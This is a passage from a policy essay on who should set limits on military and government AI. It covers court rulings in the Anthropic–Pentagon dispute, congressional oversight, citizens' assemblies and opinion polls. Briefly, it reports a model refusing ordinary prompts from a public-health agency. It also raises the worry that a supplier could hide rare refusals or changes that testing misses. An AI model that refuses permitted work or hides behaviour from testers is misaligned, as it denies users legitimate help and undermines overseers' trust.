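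Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that neighbouring words in the statute, such as "sabotage", show that Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that, on the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicated that it had other threats in mind.

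The rulings differ largely because they applied different statutes. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, and Congress had given the D.C. Circuit sole power to review designations under the 2018 law. But the statutes do not explain the judges' disagreement about free speech. Lin noted that the Pentagon's records contained no supply chain concern about Anthropic until the dispute reached the press, and that Michael complained in his memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that this advocacy had not caused the exclusion.

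Lin's case also covered more than the D.C. Circuit's. It included Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, and the government's lawyers conceded that the ban had no basis in statute. Those measures look more like punishment than a decision to keep one product out of military systems does.

The judges also differed about the technical risk. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see the military's prompts and cannot alter Claude or shut it down once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then stopped arguing that the company could interfere during an operation and argued instead that it might hide a change in a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each version before using it. Katsas focused on the future versions, reasoning that the department could not rely on AI "trapped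 in amber" and that Anthropic's training would shape every replacement. Tests of any supplier's model can miss a refusal that occurs only in rare conditions, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models.

For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider measures. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the September decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the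 full court would probably grant it. The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The two courts decided whether procurement laws and the Constitution allowed the government to treat a supplier in this way, and neither had to decide who should set the limits on military AI.

### Against a supplier's veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide what happens to the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Apart from the insults, this is a serious democratic argument. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off a programme's funding, but neither can dismiss a company's board over its views on war.

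Commanders also need to know that their software will carry out any lawful order. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is right, the offer of an exception would have given the company's executives a part in urgent military decisions.

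The problem is harder when a limit is trained into the model. The two disputed restrictions were terms in a contract, which both parties could read and a court could interpret. But Anthropic also trains Claude to follow principles the company wrote, and officials cannot read a trained tendency the way they can read a contract clause. In 2025, users at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, learned of this kind of limit only when the commercial version of Claude refused some of their prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests malice.

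Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a system that a mission depends on. Thayer, whose brief was the only one supporting the government at the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

That concession leaves the government with the ordinary remedy of buying from someone else, as Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A refusal to sell becomes a veto only when the buyer cannot buy elsewhere. The Pentagon came close to that position because it had a single supplier, and it gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. A second supplier, ready to take over, would have protected it from Anthropic's terms better than the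 supply-risk designation did.

### For letting suppliers refuse

The people who build a model often know best where it fails. Amodei wrote to Michael that Anthropic's proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". A company that sets a maximum load for its transport aircraft is not taking command of the air force, and most pilots would want to know the limit. The Pentagon can also test a claim about reliability.

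A moral refusal needs a different defence. Employees and owners of a company are free to decline work they think is wrong, and a democracy has reasons to want people who can refuse. As AI replaces soldiers and engineers who could have refused an order, the government still needs the cooperation of other people, some of whom work for its software suppliers.

Anthropic stated its limits before the Pentagon signed any new agreement and offered to help the department switch to another supplier. Henderson distinguished such "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions from the hidden acts she thought Congress had in mind. A supplier that secretly weakened its product would deserve much less sympathy.

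A supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard for the public, however. The company can change its terms whenever it likes, and Anthropic had already loosened most of its own. A competitor can take the contract, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time Anthropic lost its place. Anthropic also couldn't see how the military used Claude, so it depended on the military to respect the two limits. Its refusal may have helped most by attracting publicity, which turned a contract negotiation into an argument that voters and legislators could join.

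### Leaving it to legislation

A statute could bind every agency and supplier, regardless of who ran them, and voters could change it through their representatives. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, wants public rules on how governments use AI, and doesn't want "military tacticians" to dictate when important systems come under autonomous control. Anthropic's objection to surveillance also supports legislation. If the law has not kept up with what AI can do, Congress should update it, because a clause in one company's contract does not change the law.

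The obvious weakness of leaving these limits to Congress is that it has not passed a law setting them. The Senate committee's draft would restrict the use of AI for domestic surveillance. Until a law passes, those who side with the government can argue that Congress has left to the president whatever it has not forbidden, and the company's supporters can answer that a refusal is most valuable when the law has a gap.

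Both overstate what Congress's silence means. Congress may be silent because it is deadlocked, or because most members have never heard of the programme. Its silence does not show that it approves of a use, nor does it give a company authority to govern on the public's behalf.

### A lawful programme and a mistaken company

Suppose an intelligence agency buys location records, purchase histories and social media posts from data brokers. An AI model combines them into daily profiles of 40 million Americans, which include the protests each person attended. The agency's lawyers conclude, reasonably, that no statute forbids this.

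If the government alone sets the limits, the programme runs, and voters can't object at the next election because it is secret. If suppliers can refuse, one may decline the contract, which delays the agency until it finds another. A supplier that has already delivered its model may never learn how the agency is using it. A law requiring a judge's approval for such profiles would stop the programme whichever model it ran on, provided somebody outside the agency could discover a breach.

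Now suppose that a company bans its model from any system that fires without a person's approval. A base abroad faces attacks by dozens of small drones at once. In realistic trials the model reacts in time and makes fewer mistakes than the crews, but the company's engineers are relying on tests of an older version and will not relax the ban. Here the government's position gives the best result, because the government can weigh the new evidence and soldiers may die while lawyers negotiate. If a rival supplier could provide a suitable model without the ban, the damage would be limited to a delay.

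Legislation is not obviously better in this case. Congress could authorise automatic defences at bases, but it could also make the same mistake as the company. A mistaken statute would be worse than a mistaken contract, because it would bind every supplier and take longer to correct.

The two cases suggest that Congress should set the outer limits, with a quick procedure for revising those that rest on evidence about reliability. Within those limits, a supplier could refuse a use, as long as it did so before signing a contract and gave long notice before withdrawing. The government could then use another supplier but could not punish the company for its terms. This arrangement would deal with the base fairly well, but it would help with the profiles only if Congress knew enough about secret programmes to see that a law was needed.

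### Secret agencies and opaque systems

In *The Double Black Box*, the legal scholar Deeks (2025) explains why a legislature often does not know how national security agencies use AI. The agencies are one black box, because classification hides what they decide and why. The AI systems are a second, because even the officials who use them and the programmers who build them generally cannot trace how a system reached its answer.

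The public cannot inspect secret decisions, so democracies rely on other people and institutions to do it on its behalf. Deeks calls them "secrecy surrogates". The traditional ones in the US are congressional committees, courts, agency lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers. Deeks adds foreign allies, states and localities, and technology companies. AI makes most surrogates' work harder.

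Members of the relevant congressional committees can see classified programmes, though often with difficulty, but they have few staff and limited expertise. Congress has long struggled to understand technically complex programmes, and Deeks judges that it was "woefully undereducated about AI" until mid-2023. A committee might learn that an agency has bought a targeting system but be unable to tell whether it works well.

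In Just Security, Deeks proposes a framework statute for high-risk uses of AI, modelled on the law that governs covert action. That law requires the president to approve each operation in a written finding and to notify the intelligence committees, normally beforehand. Under a similar law for AI, the president would have to approve the 40 million profiles in writing and tell a few members of Congress about them. If Congress cannot agree on such a statute, Deeks proposes that it at least require regular reports on AI in national security. Congress could also set up a joint committee on AI with a permanent expert staff.

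Reporting duties are of little use if the reports omit the required information. Section 3252 already required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work. The California court found that the six identical letters he sent contained no such discussion. Congress did not ask for more. A new law on AI would need to set a consequence for inadequate notices, such as barring the agency from spending money on the system until the committee has received a proper one.

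**Courts.** Few disputes over secret operations reach a judge, and when one does, the judge usually defers to the executive. *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from the book, adds that judges' unfamiliarity with the technology makes them less likely to assign blame. It describes an earlier case, not involving AI, in which intelligence officials misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and so misinformed the court that supervises them. Deeks expects such errors to become common with machine-learning systems.

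The Anthropic cases give some support to both sides. Lin examined the government's technical claims closely enough that the government abandoned one, while the D.C. Circuit said that assessments of national security call for "more deference". But Anthropic knew that the government had acted against it and could afford to sue, whereas the people in the 40 million profiles would not know they had a reason to sue.

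Lawyers inside the executive branch matter most where courts seldom intervene. They can question an official about the reasons for a decision, but they often cannot find out which factors determine a model's output. If a contractor built the model, they may be unable to trace its training data, so they may not know whether the data was collected illegally. They may also have to decide whether a treaty allows a machine to make a judgment that the drafters assumed a person would make. Meanwhile, power shifts to the engineers, who choose which outcomes a system prioritizes and may have no training in law or policy.

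Deeks proposes involving lawyers before an agency decides to build or buy a system, and having them work closely with the agency's engineers. The executive would also set up a cross-department review of high-risk tools, like the reviews Presidents Obama and Biden used for targeted killings. This is the easiest of the proposals to adopt because a president can do it without Congress, but the next president can drop it just as easily.

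**Inspectors general and whistleblowers.** An inspector general is an agency's internal watchdog, with access to its classified files. Those files might show that an officer approved a strike recommended by software, but not why the software recommended it. Secrecy already makes it hard to find who is at fault, since outsiders can't always tell whether the Pentagon or the CIA carried out a drone strike. With AI, the fault might also lie with developers, data suppliers or testers. Deeks calls the result "double unaccountability".

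Leaks may become less effective as well. A whistleblower has to recognise that something is wrong, and few officials understand these systems. Staff of an AI commission created by Congress interviewed many officials who "freely admit they do not understand basic AI concepts". Records of a system's inputs and outputs would help inspectors more than they would help whistleblowers, who would still need someone to explain the records.

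Deeks expects AI companies to restrain government agencies in ways that outsiders cannot, because the companies understand the technology and make products the government needs. The public can add some pressure, because its views on ordinary commercial AI shape the products that agencies later buy.

Yet companies also make the secrecy worse. Freedom of information law does not apply to contractors, and the public rarely sees their contracts. According to Deeks, many company officials pay less attention to the laws of war than the military does. Anthropic acted as Deeks hoped a company might, and the government tried to cut it off from all federal work. If the September ruling stands, other companies will have a strong reason not to voice their objections. Congress could protect this check by amending the 2018 law so that openly enforcing a contract term does not count as manipulation.

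**Allies, states and cities.** Allies often know something about the tools that US forces develop, and they can attach conditions to their cooperation. An ally that supplies intelligence could ask how software will use it, and one that provides an airbase could ask how software will choose targets for strikes launched from there. State and local governments can do the same when federal agencies want their information or infrastructure. This leverage exists only where the federal government needs help, and an ally's voters may want different limits than American voters do. Allies also have little reason to oppose surveillance within the United States, so they are a poor safeguard against it.

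Deeks does not claim that any of these remedies is enough. Most would give a few more people access to secrets and the expertise to understand them. Someone would then be more likely to notice a bad programme, but might not have the power to stop it.

### How Britain's Parliament does it

In Britain, the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, set up a committee on AI in weapon systems in January 2023. The committee questioned ministers, officers, engineers and campaigners, mostly in open session, and published *Proceed with Caution* that December. It asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, ensure human control over them, and lead international efforts to keep AI out of nuclear command. It also asked that Parliament get enough information and time to examine the policy, and warned ministers not to use secrecy to avoid accountability.

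By convention, the government had to reply in writing. It did so in February 2024 and declined to adopt a definition. The committee could not force it to adopt one, because Lords committees can only make recommendations. British governments can also deploy forces and buy weapons without a new statute, and because they usually have a majority in the House of Commons, Parliament seldom passes a defence law they do not want.

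Congress has far more power than the British committee. It passes a defence act almost every year and can attach conditions to defence funding. But much of what it learns about particular weapons comes in closed briefings, and the public may see only the resulting text. In the British inquiry, the government gave its reasons publicly, including its reasons for saying no, so anyone could dispute them. But the committee could not make the government act on its advice.

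For secret programmes the two countries are more alike. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of members of both houses, can examine classified work by the intelligence agencies. Ministers can withhold some material from it, and the prime minister can have passages removed from its reports. A programme like the one involving the 40 million profiles would go to that committee, and a public inquiry would probably never hear of it.

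Congress could combine the two methods. Every few years, a public inquiry would examine which decisions AI may make and require the administration to publish its principles and defend them in writing. A smaller committee with security clearance and its own engineers would then check classified systems against those principles, and could block funding for any that broke them. Its members could not tell the public what they had seen, but they could report how many systems they had examined and how many had failed.

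## Letting citizens decide: assemblies, polls and votes

Presidents, legislators, officers and AI companies have an interest in which decisions AI may make. A president who can use force through software needs fewer people to agree. An AI company earns more when its system has a larger role. Legislators may avoid the subject, because voting on it would make them partly to blame if a missile got through or a hospital lost power. The passengers on the airliner and the residents of the darkened districts have more at stake, but usually have no part in writing the rule. This is the main argument for letting citizens help set AI's role directly, not only through elected representatives.

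Citizens have interests too, and voters in a large city could outvote those in a rural area on whose power should be cut first. But few citizens have a career or a contract that depends on AI's role, and people chosen by lot do not have to win the next election.

### How the three methods work

A *citizens' assembly* is a group of citizens chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Organisers contact many people at random, then draw members from those willing to take part, so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and region. Recruiters for a European Union panel on crisis preparedness knocked on doors in 150 randomly selected places, according to Mehr Demokratie's *EU seeks citizens' support for preparedness*. Members usually meet over several weekends, question experts and campaigners, talk in small groups and vote on a final text. They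 can write their own options, which makes assemblies suited to complicated rules with many exceptions.

A *deliberative poll* surveys a random sample of people before and after they are briefed on a subject and discuss it, often with a control group that does not deliberate. James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, began developing the method in the late 1980s and ran the first one in Britain in 1994, as Colorado Politics (2026) recounts. Participants don't have to agree, but they can answer only the organisers' questions. Their second set of answers is an estimate of what the public would think if it had time to learn about the subject.

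A referendum gives every voter a say, and its result can have legal force. But the ballot offers only one text or a few, and most voters will not study it at length. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, describes this as a conflict between scale and quality, because small groups can have an informed exchange but leave most people out, while referendums include everyone but sacrifice depth.

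Ireland has used a citizens' assembly to prepare for a referendum. In 2017 the assembly, made up of 99 citizens and a chair, recommended replacing the country's constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament turned the recommendation into a proposal, and 66 percent of voters approved it in 2018.

### How a result could bind a legislature

Most constitutions leave lawmaking to elected representatives, so a citizens' assembly can normally only advise them. A legislature can still make that advice hard to ignore. In Belgium's German-speaking community, parliament must debate the recommendations of its citizens' assemblies and give reasons for rejecting any of them. A stronger law, passed before the assembly meets, would guarantee a vote on the assembly's proposal, without amendments, by a fixed date. Legislators could still reject the proposal, but voters would know who had voted against it. The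 law could also send a rejected proposal to a referendum.

The US Constitution gives federal lawmaking to Congress and contains no procedure for a national referendum, so a national vote on autonomous weapons could only be advisory. Many states, however, let voters pass statutes themselves. In California, the legislature cannot change such a statute without voters' approval unless the statute allows it. Voters in such a state could probably decide the order in which utilities cut off districts, but not what an air-defence system may do.

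The drawback of such protection is that if new software made the order obsolete, the state might have to wait for another election to correct it. A ballot measure on AI should therefore specify who may revise its technical parts, and how.

### When people deliberated about AI

In Norway, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, 2024) tested whether learning about AI changes how much people want government to use it. In 2022 they held two one-day deliberative polls on three uses of AI: deciding where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to parole. They invited 24,001 randomly drawn people and recruited 207, of whom 118 deliberated between two surveys and 89 formed the control group. Participants read a briefing, talked in randomly assigned groups, and voted on which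 questions to put to experts.

They rated each use from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), with 4 as the neutral point. Arnesen and colleagues' supplementary tables give these averages:

| Use of AI | Deliberated: before | Deliberated: after | Control: before | Control: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
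| Parole | 3.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Among people who deliberated, support for all three uses rose by almost a point, while it barely moved in the control group. On parole, the average went from mild opposition to mild support. The participants were not quite typical, since 61 percent had higher education, compared with 37 percent of everyone invited. A bigger limitation is that the questions were about whether authorities should be open to using AI in these decisions, which could mean anything from a forecast on a caseworker's screen to software that decides alone. The study therefore shows that learning raised support for AI, but it doesn't show how large a role people would accept.

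In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in Colorado's law on AI that makes predictions about people. The topics included work, healthcare, housing and the legal duties of AI developers. The national control group had 273 members and the Colorado control group had 67. Even with random samples, a result near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 7 points for the national group and 14 for the Colorado group, so the Colorado group was too small to settle a close question for the state.

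Belgium convened an assembly of sixty Belgians drawn by lot, who met over three weekends between February and April 2024. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU published their nine messages in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), on topics ranging from work and education to deepfakes. In one, the members named a "human in the loop" and human contact as the two foundations for developing AI. They also wanted every profession to keep enough knowledge to take over when AI fails, for example during a cyberattack or a power outage. A similar argument supports making missile crews practise with the automatic mode switched off.

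None of these three exercises was about defence or power grids, but some others came closer. In spring 2026, 150 people from all 27 EU countries deliberated for almost three months on preparing for emergencies and made 20 recommendations, according to the European Commission's *Commission receives 20 citizens' recommendations to strengthen emergency preparedness in the EU* (2026). The recommendations included a secure European digital infrastructure and local citizens' panels on preparedness, according to the Bulgarian news agency BTA's *European Citizens' Panel on Preparedness Adopts 20 Recommendations for Crisis Readiness*. The panel shows that citizens can deliberate on emergency preparedness, but it was not asked to decide what software may do in an emergency.

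People in nine European countries discussed national security at twelve day-long "citizen summits" after Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance. In *Developing the Citizen Summit Method*, Dibb, Ball and Degli Esposti (2025) report on the two summits in Birmingham, where 214 people discussed cameras that match images to a database and software that reads internet traffic. Participants first watched short films of people from security bodies, industry, regulators and campaign groups giving their views.

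At the end, 90 percent of the Birmingham participants believed that such technology helps national security. Yet 30 percent said the day had made them more negative about it, twice as many as said it had made them more positive. The share worried about personal privacy rose from 35 to 69 percent. In Norway, by contrast, learning about AI had made people keener on it. Deliberation can evidently shift opinion either way, so neither supporters nor opponents of military AI can count on it to increase support for their position.

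Trust may explain some of the difference. Across the nine countries, Dibb and colleagues found that people's support depended mainly on whether they trusted the institutions using the technology. In Birmingham only 16 percent agreed that security agencies with smart cameras do not abuse their power. Norwegians may have had more trust in the agencies that settle refugees and arrange sick-leave meetings. If so, members of an assembly on air defence would partly be judging the armed forces, even if the organisers tried to limit the discussion to the software.

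### What surveys find, and how wording changes it

Surveys reach many more people than assemblies do, but most respondents answer without having studied the subject. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The uses ranged from the mildest, analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes, to the most extreme, a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

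This last use had the least support in every country, but its average fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89. Describing it as a defence system probably raised support, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more principled opposition.

The best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society. Moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no connection with support for the six uses overall, though it did matter for the fully autonomous use. Many people seem to judge military AI by their opinion of AI as a whole, which may come from chatbots and news about jobs. That opinion is a poor basis for a rule about missiles, so it makes sense to give people time to consider the particular decision.

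Five US polls from 2025 and 2026 show how much answers depend on the question. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports a Gallup survey. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covered 1,202 adults, who read arguments from both sides before answering. The other three polls were Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), with 1,976 adults, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), with 2,200, and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with 1,397.

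| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | A human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force | 79% agree |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Decisions about lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment" | 75% agree, 11% disagree |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | AI weapons may ever "decide on their own when to take a human life" | 29% agree, 57% disagree |
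| Quinnipiac University Poll | The military using AI to select military targets | 36% support, 51% oppose |
| Vigers and Lall | The US developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons | 39% support, 48% oppose |
| Vigers and Lall | The same, if other nations develop them first | 53% support, 32% oppose |
| Morning Consult | Developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, with "research but not deploy" as another choice | 21% deploy, 49% research only, 13% neither |
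| Program for Public Consultation | The US working for a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons | 74% in favour |

Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the same people both questions. Three-quarters wanted meaningful human judgment, but only 57 percent rejected weapons that decide alone. The percentages overlap, so at least 4 percent of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Few people will disagree with a phrase like "meaningful human judgment", so a campaigner who wants a high percentage can choose it.

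The same group's press release, headed *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, overstated support for limits on surveillance. In it, Rocco cited the 75 percent who wanted human judgment and the 76 percent who were concerned about surveillance, but being concerned about surveillance is not the same as supporting a law against it. When pollsters asked directly about limits on the government's AI surveillance tools, 57 percent supported them.

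Mentioning rivals has an even larger effect. In the Gallup survey, it raised support for autonomous weapons by 14 points, from a minority to a majority. A treaty would remove the same worry by binding other countries too, which may partly explain why 74 percent favoured one, down from 81 percent in 2024. Between 60 and 64 percent of respondents also found the arguments against it convincing, so many must have seen merit on both sides.

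Poll results on the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon varied similarly. Morning Consult found 53 percent in favour of letting AI companies restrict the use of their technology and 29 percent in favour of requiring them to give the military full access. In March, YouGov (2026) found 44 percent for letting companies restrict military use and 25 percent for letting the military use AI as it wants. When a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation included a compromise, 41 percent chose to have the government negotiate limits or safeguards, while 12 percent would force the company to comply. More than half of Morning Consult's respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

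In the same survey, 22 percent of respondents chose an independent scientific or ethics review board when asked whom they trust to make decisions on AI, more than chose any other institution. The military and AI companies each received 14 percent, and a quarter of respondents were not sure. This gives some support to handing such decisions to a new body, though no institution won a majority.

Quinnipiac also asked about giving decisions to whoever performs better. Even if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a person at reading medical scans, only 3 percent of respondents would rely on it alone, while 81 percent wanted both the tool and a person. But survey respondents can add a doctor while giving up little, whereas a ship's crew with four seconds left cannot combine human and AI judgment in the same way.

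None of these questions was about who should choose the districts that lose power. Broader surveys are a weak substitute. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85 percent of Americans have that concern, but 27 percent were only "somewhat concerned", and the question named no particular system. In Britain, CENTRIC (2025) consulted more than 10,000 people about police use of AI in situations that included national security, and found that they wanted independent oversight of every use. A utility could reasonably infer from such results that customers want somebody to check its software, but not whether they would allow the software to make the cuts.

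### Votes on reactors and fighter jets

Citizens have decided technical questions about energy and defence before. In 2017 South Korea's government had to decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, that President Moon Jae-in had promised to scrap. It stopped construction for three months and gave the question to a randomly selected group of citizens. After a month of study and a three-day meeting, 59.5 percent of the 471 who voted chose to finish the reactors. A majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. The government accepted the result, although it went against the president's promise.

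The participants separated the question of what to do with half-built reactors from the question of what to do about nuclear power, though politicians often treat the two as one. An assembly on AI would similarly need to distinguish firing automatically at rockets from using autonomous weapons in general.

In the late 1990s, eight Texas power companies used deliberative polls to help plan where their electricity should come from. On average, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 percent to 84 percent. Survey answers may overstate what customers would actually pay, but the companies did go on to invest in wind power.

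Swiss voters regularly decide on military spending. In 2014 they rejected the purchase of the Swedish Gripen fighter. In 2020 the government asked them only whether it could spend up to 6 billion francs on new fighters, and 50.1 percent agreed. The next year the government chose the American F-35, which specialists had picked within that limit. A legislature could divide a decision about AI in the same way, letting citizens decide what role AI should have and engineers choose the system.

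These cases are good evidence that ordinary people can learn enough about a complicated technology to make a sensible choice. They are weaker evidence about AI in weapons, because a reactor's design does not change every few months and the arguments for and against it were public.

### Secret information

A citizens' assembly on air defence could not see the most important figures, such as how often the software mistakes an airliner for a missile, because they are classified. Secrecy hampers legislators too, but a few of them have security clearance.

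Much of the decision does not depend on secrets, though. Members do not need to know a radar's range to decide how many sailors' lives it is worth risking to avoid shooting down an airliner. They can also recommend letting the system fire by itself on the condition that independent testers confirm that it misidentifies civilian aircraft less often than trained crews do. Only the testers would need security clearance.

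US criminal courts already have a comparable procedure, in which a judge can approve an unclassified summary of classified evidence for the jury. Its weakness is that whoever writes the summary can slant it. If the Pentagon alone wrote the assembly's summary, members would hear the evidence from the department with the greatest interest in their answer. It would be safer to use a reviewer with a security clearance, chosen by both supporters and opponents of the system.

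### Who writes the question

Organisers can influence the result in advance through the options they offer. Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power gave voters three options, all of which involved eventually phasing it out, so people who wanted to keep it permanently had nothing to vote for. Parliament then set a 2010 deadline for closing the last reactor but later dropped it, and six reactors still operate.

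According to the European Commission's *Building a resilient Europe*, one question for the EU's preparedness panel was how to make sure that the Commission's own preparedness strategy was inclusive and effective. This question also took the strategy for granted, since it was about how members would improve the strategy and not whether they would reject it.

Money can have a similar effect. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes a deliberation on chatbots with 1,545 participants in four countries, part of a series of consultations by Meta, which makes chatbots. Participants in a forum on how chatbots should behave are unlikely to end up debating whether Meta should make them. Weinberg is also concerned that private firms supply much of the software now used to summarise public discussions, and that this software can leave out unusual opinions. An assembly on the role of AI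 would do well to have people write its summaries.

Good procedure reduces these problems. The Program for Public Consultation has experts from each side review its briefings, and an assembly can let its members call their own witnesses and reword the question. Organisers could also test several wordings on separate samples beforehand and publish how the answers differed. A government that expects an unwelcome answer can still decline to hold an assembly, but letting citizens start one by petition would help. Belgians can already propose that members of parliament debate a subject with citizens chosen by lot, according to the country's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs.

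### Recommendations that lead nowhere

Governments often go ahead with their original plans after hearing from an assembly. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-citizen climate convention "without filter". He rejected some of them in 2020, and the government and parliament weakened others.

Negotiations on the EU's AI Act had only just finished when Belgium's citizens' panel on AI met, so its members could not influence the most important law on their subject. They noticed "some distance" between citizens' concerns and the Act, according to *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, published by the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU. In their report, they asked decision-makers to follow up on their work and complained that the Belgian media had shown little interest.

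A legislature might have good reasons to ignore an assembly. It answers to all the voters, and nobody elected the 60 Belgians. The People's Panel on AI was even smaller, with 11 members who spent four days in London hearing experts (Connected by Data, 2024). Such a panel can raise concerns that specialists have missed, but 11 people should not set national policy. In an essay on three US experiments, Lukensmeyer (2026) finds Americans willing to accept the results of deliberative bodies, but warns that representativeness and accountability are hard to secure.

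A guaranteed vote in the legislature deals with both concerns, because the assembly's text gets a public answer and elected representatives remain responsible for the law.

### After an attack or a blackout

Opinion can shift quickly after a disaster. In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima nuclear accident, 94 percent of voters in an Italian referendum rejected a return to nuclear power. In June 2022, just over three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 67 percent of Danish voters chose to join the EU's defence cooperation, which Denmark had stayed out of for almost thirty years. People could demand automatic weapons after an attack by hundreds of drones, or a ban on automatic power cuts after faulty software causes a blackout.

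Legislators share this weakness with ordinary citizens. Congress authorised the use of force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with only one vote against it in the two chambers. The Danes may also have been right to change their minds, since the invasion was evidence about the danger from Russia. After a disaster, both voters and legislators lack the time to find out whether it was typical.

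An assembly can have that time. Lawmakers could hold one on a fixed schedule, every three or four years, with new members each time. If a disaster happened between assemblies, lawmakers could change the rules temporarily, and the next assembly would decide whether to keep the change.

### An assembly on missiles and power cuts

The two running examples would need separate assemblies. Air defence is a national matter, while the power cuts concern the people on one network.

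The national assembly might be asked, "When an unidentified object approaches a ship or base, what may a machine do without a person's approval?" The regional one might consider, "When electricity runs short, who or what should choose the districts to cut off, and in what order?" Both wordings allow any answer from a system that only informs to one that acts alone. Each assembly could have about 150 members, like the EU panel, and meet for four weekends.

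Members of the first assembly would hear from engineers, airline pilots, lawyers, campaigners for a ban and officers who have commanded such crews. They would study one disaster in which people misread the evidence, such as the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, and one in which software failed, such as the Patriot battery's failure at Dhahran. They could also spend an hour in a simulator with ten seconds for each decision, which would teach them more about the limits of human approval than most speeches.

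The second assembly would hear from grid operators, hospital managers, employers and people who use ventilators at home. Its members would first work with an invented map that shows what each district contains but not where any member lives. They would have to agree on an order before seeing how it affected their own streets.

The results should be specific enough for lawyers to turn into a statute. They might look like this:

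| Situation | Largest role for the system | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket approaching a base, no civilian aircraft nearby | Acts under supervision | Misidentifies fewer objects than crews do in yearly trials |
| Object that could be an aircraft carrying people | Recommends | An officer approves each shot |
| Power shortage covered by the published order | Acts alone | Hospitals are exempt, and the utility reports every cut |
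| Any departure from the published order | Recommends | A named operator decides and records the reason |

The assembly would list beside each line the number of members for and against, the minority's reasons and a date for review. A line that passed by 76 votes to 74 should carry less weight than one that passed by 140 to 10, and legislators could fairly send the closer one back for more work.

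The grid is a better place for a citizens' assembly to start than air defence, because the hardest question there is how to share a burden, and engineers have no more authority on that than anyone else. Decisions about air defence depend more on facts about the software and the enemy that assembly members cannot check. Members could still decide how much risk to accept and for whose benefit, but they would rely on others to find out whether the system met their conditions.

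## Whether a human in the decision keeps real control

A citizens' assembly might let a system recommend firing at an aircraft that could be an airliner, as long as an officer approves each shot. Reserved decisions, the Senate committee's draft and Anthropic's contract terms also rely on a person somewhere in the process. A law can ensure that an officer presses the button, but it is harder to ensure that the officer really decides, because an officer with ten seconds and one screen may have little choice but to agree with the machine.

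### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

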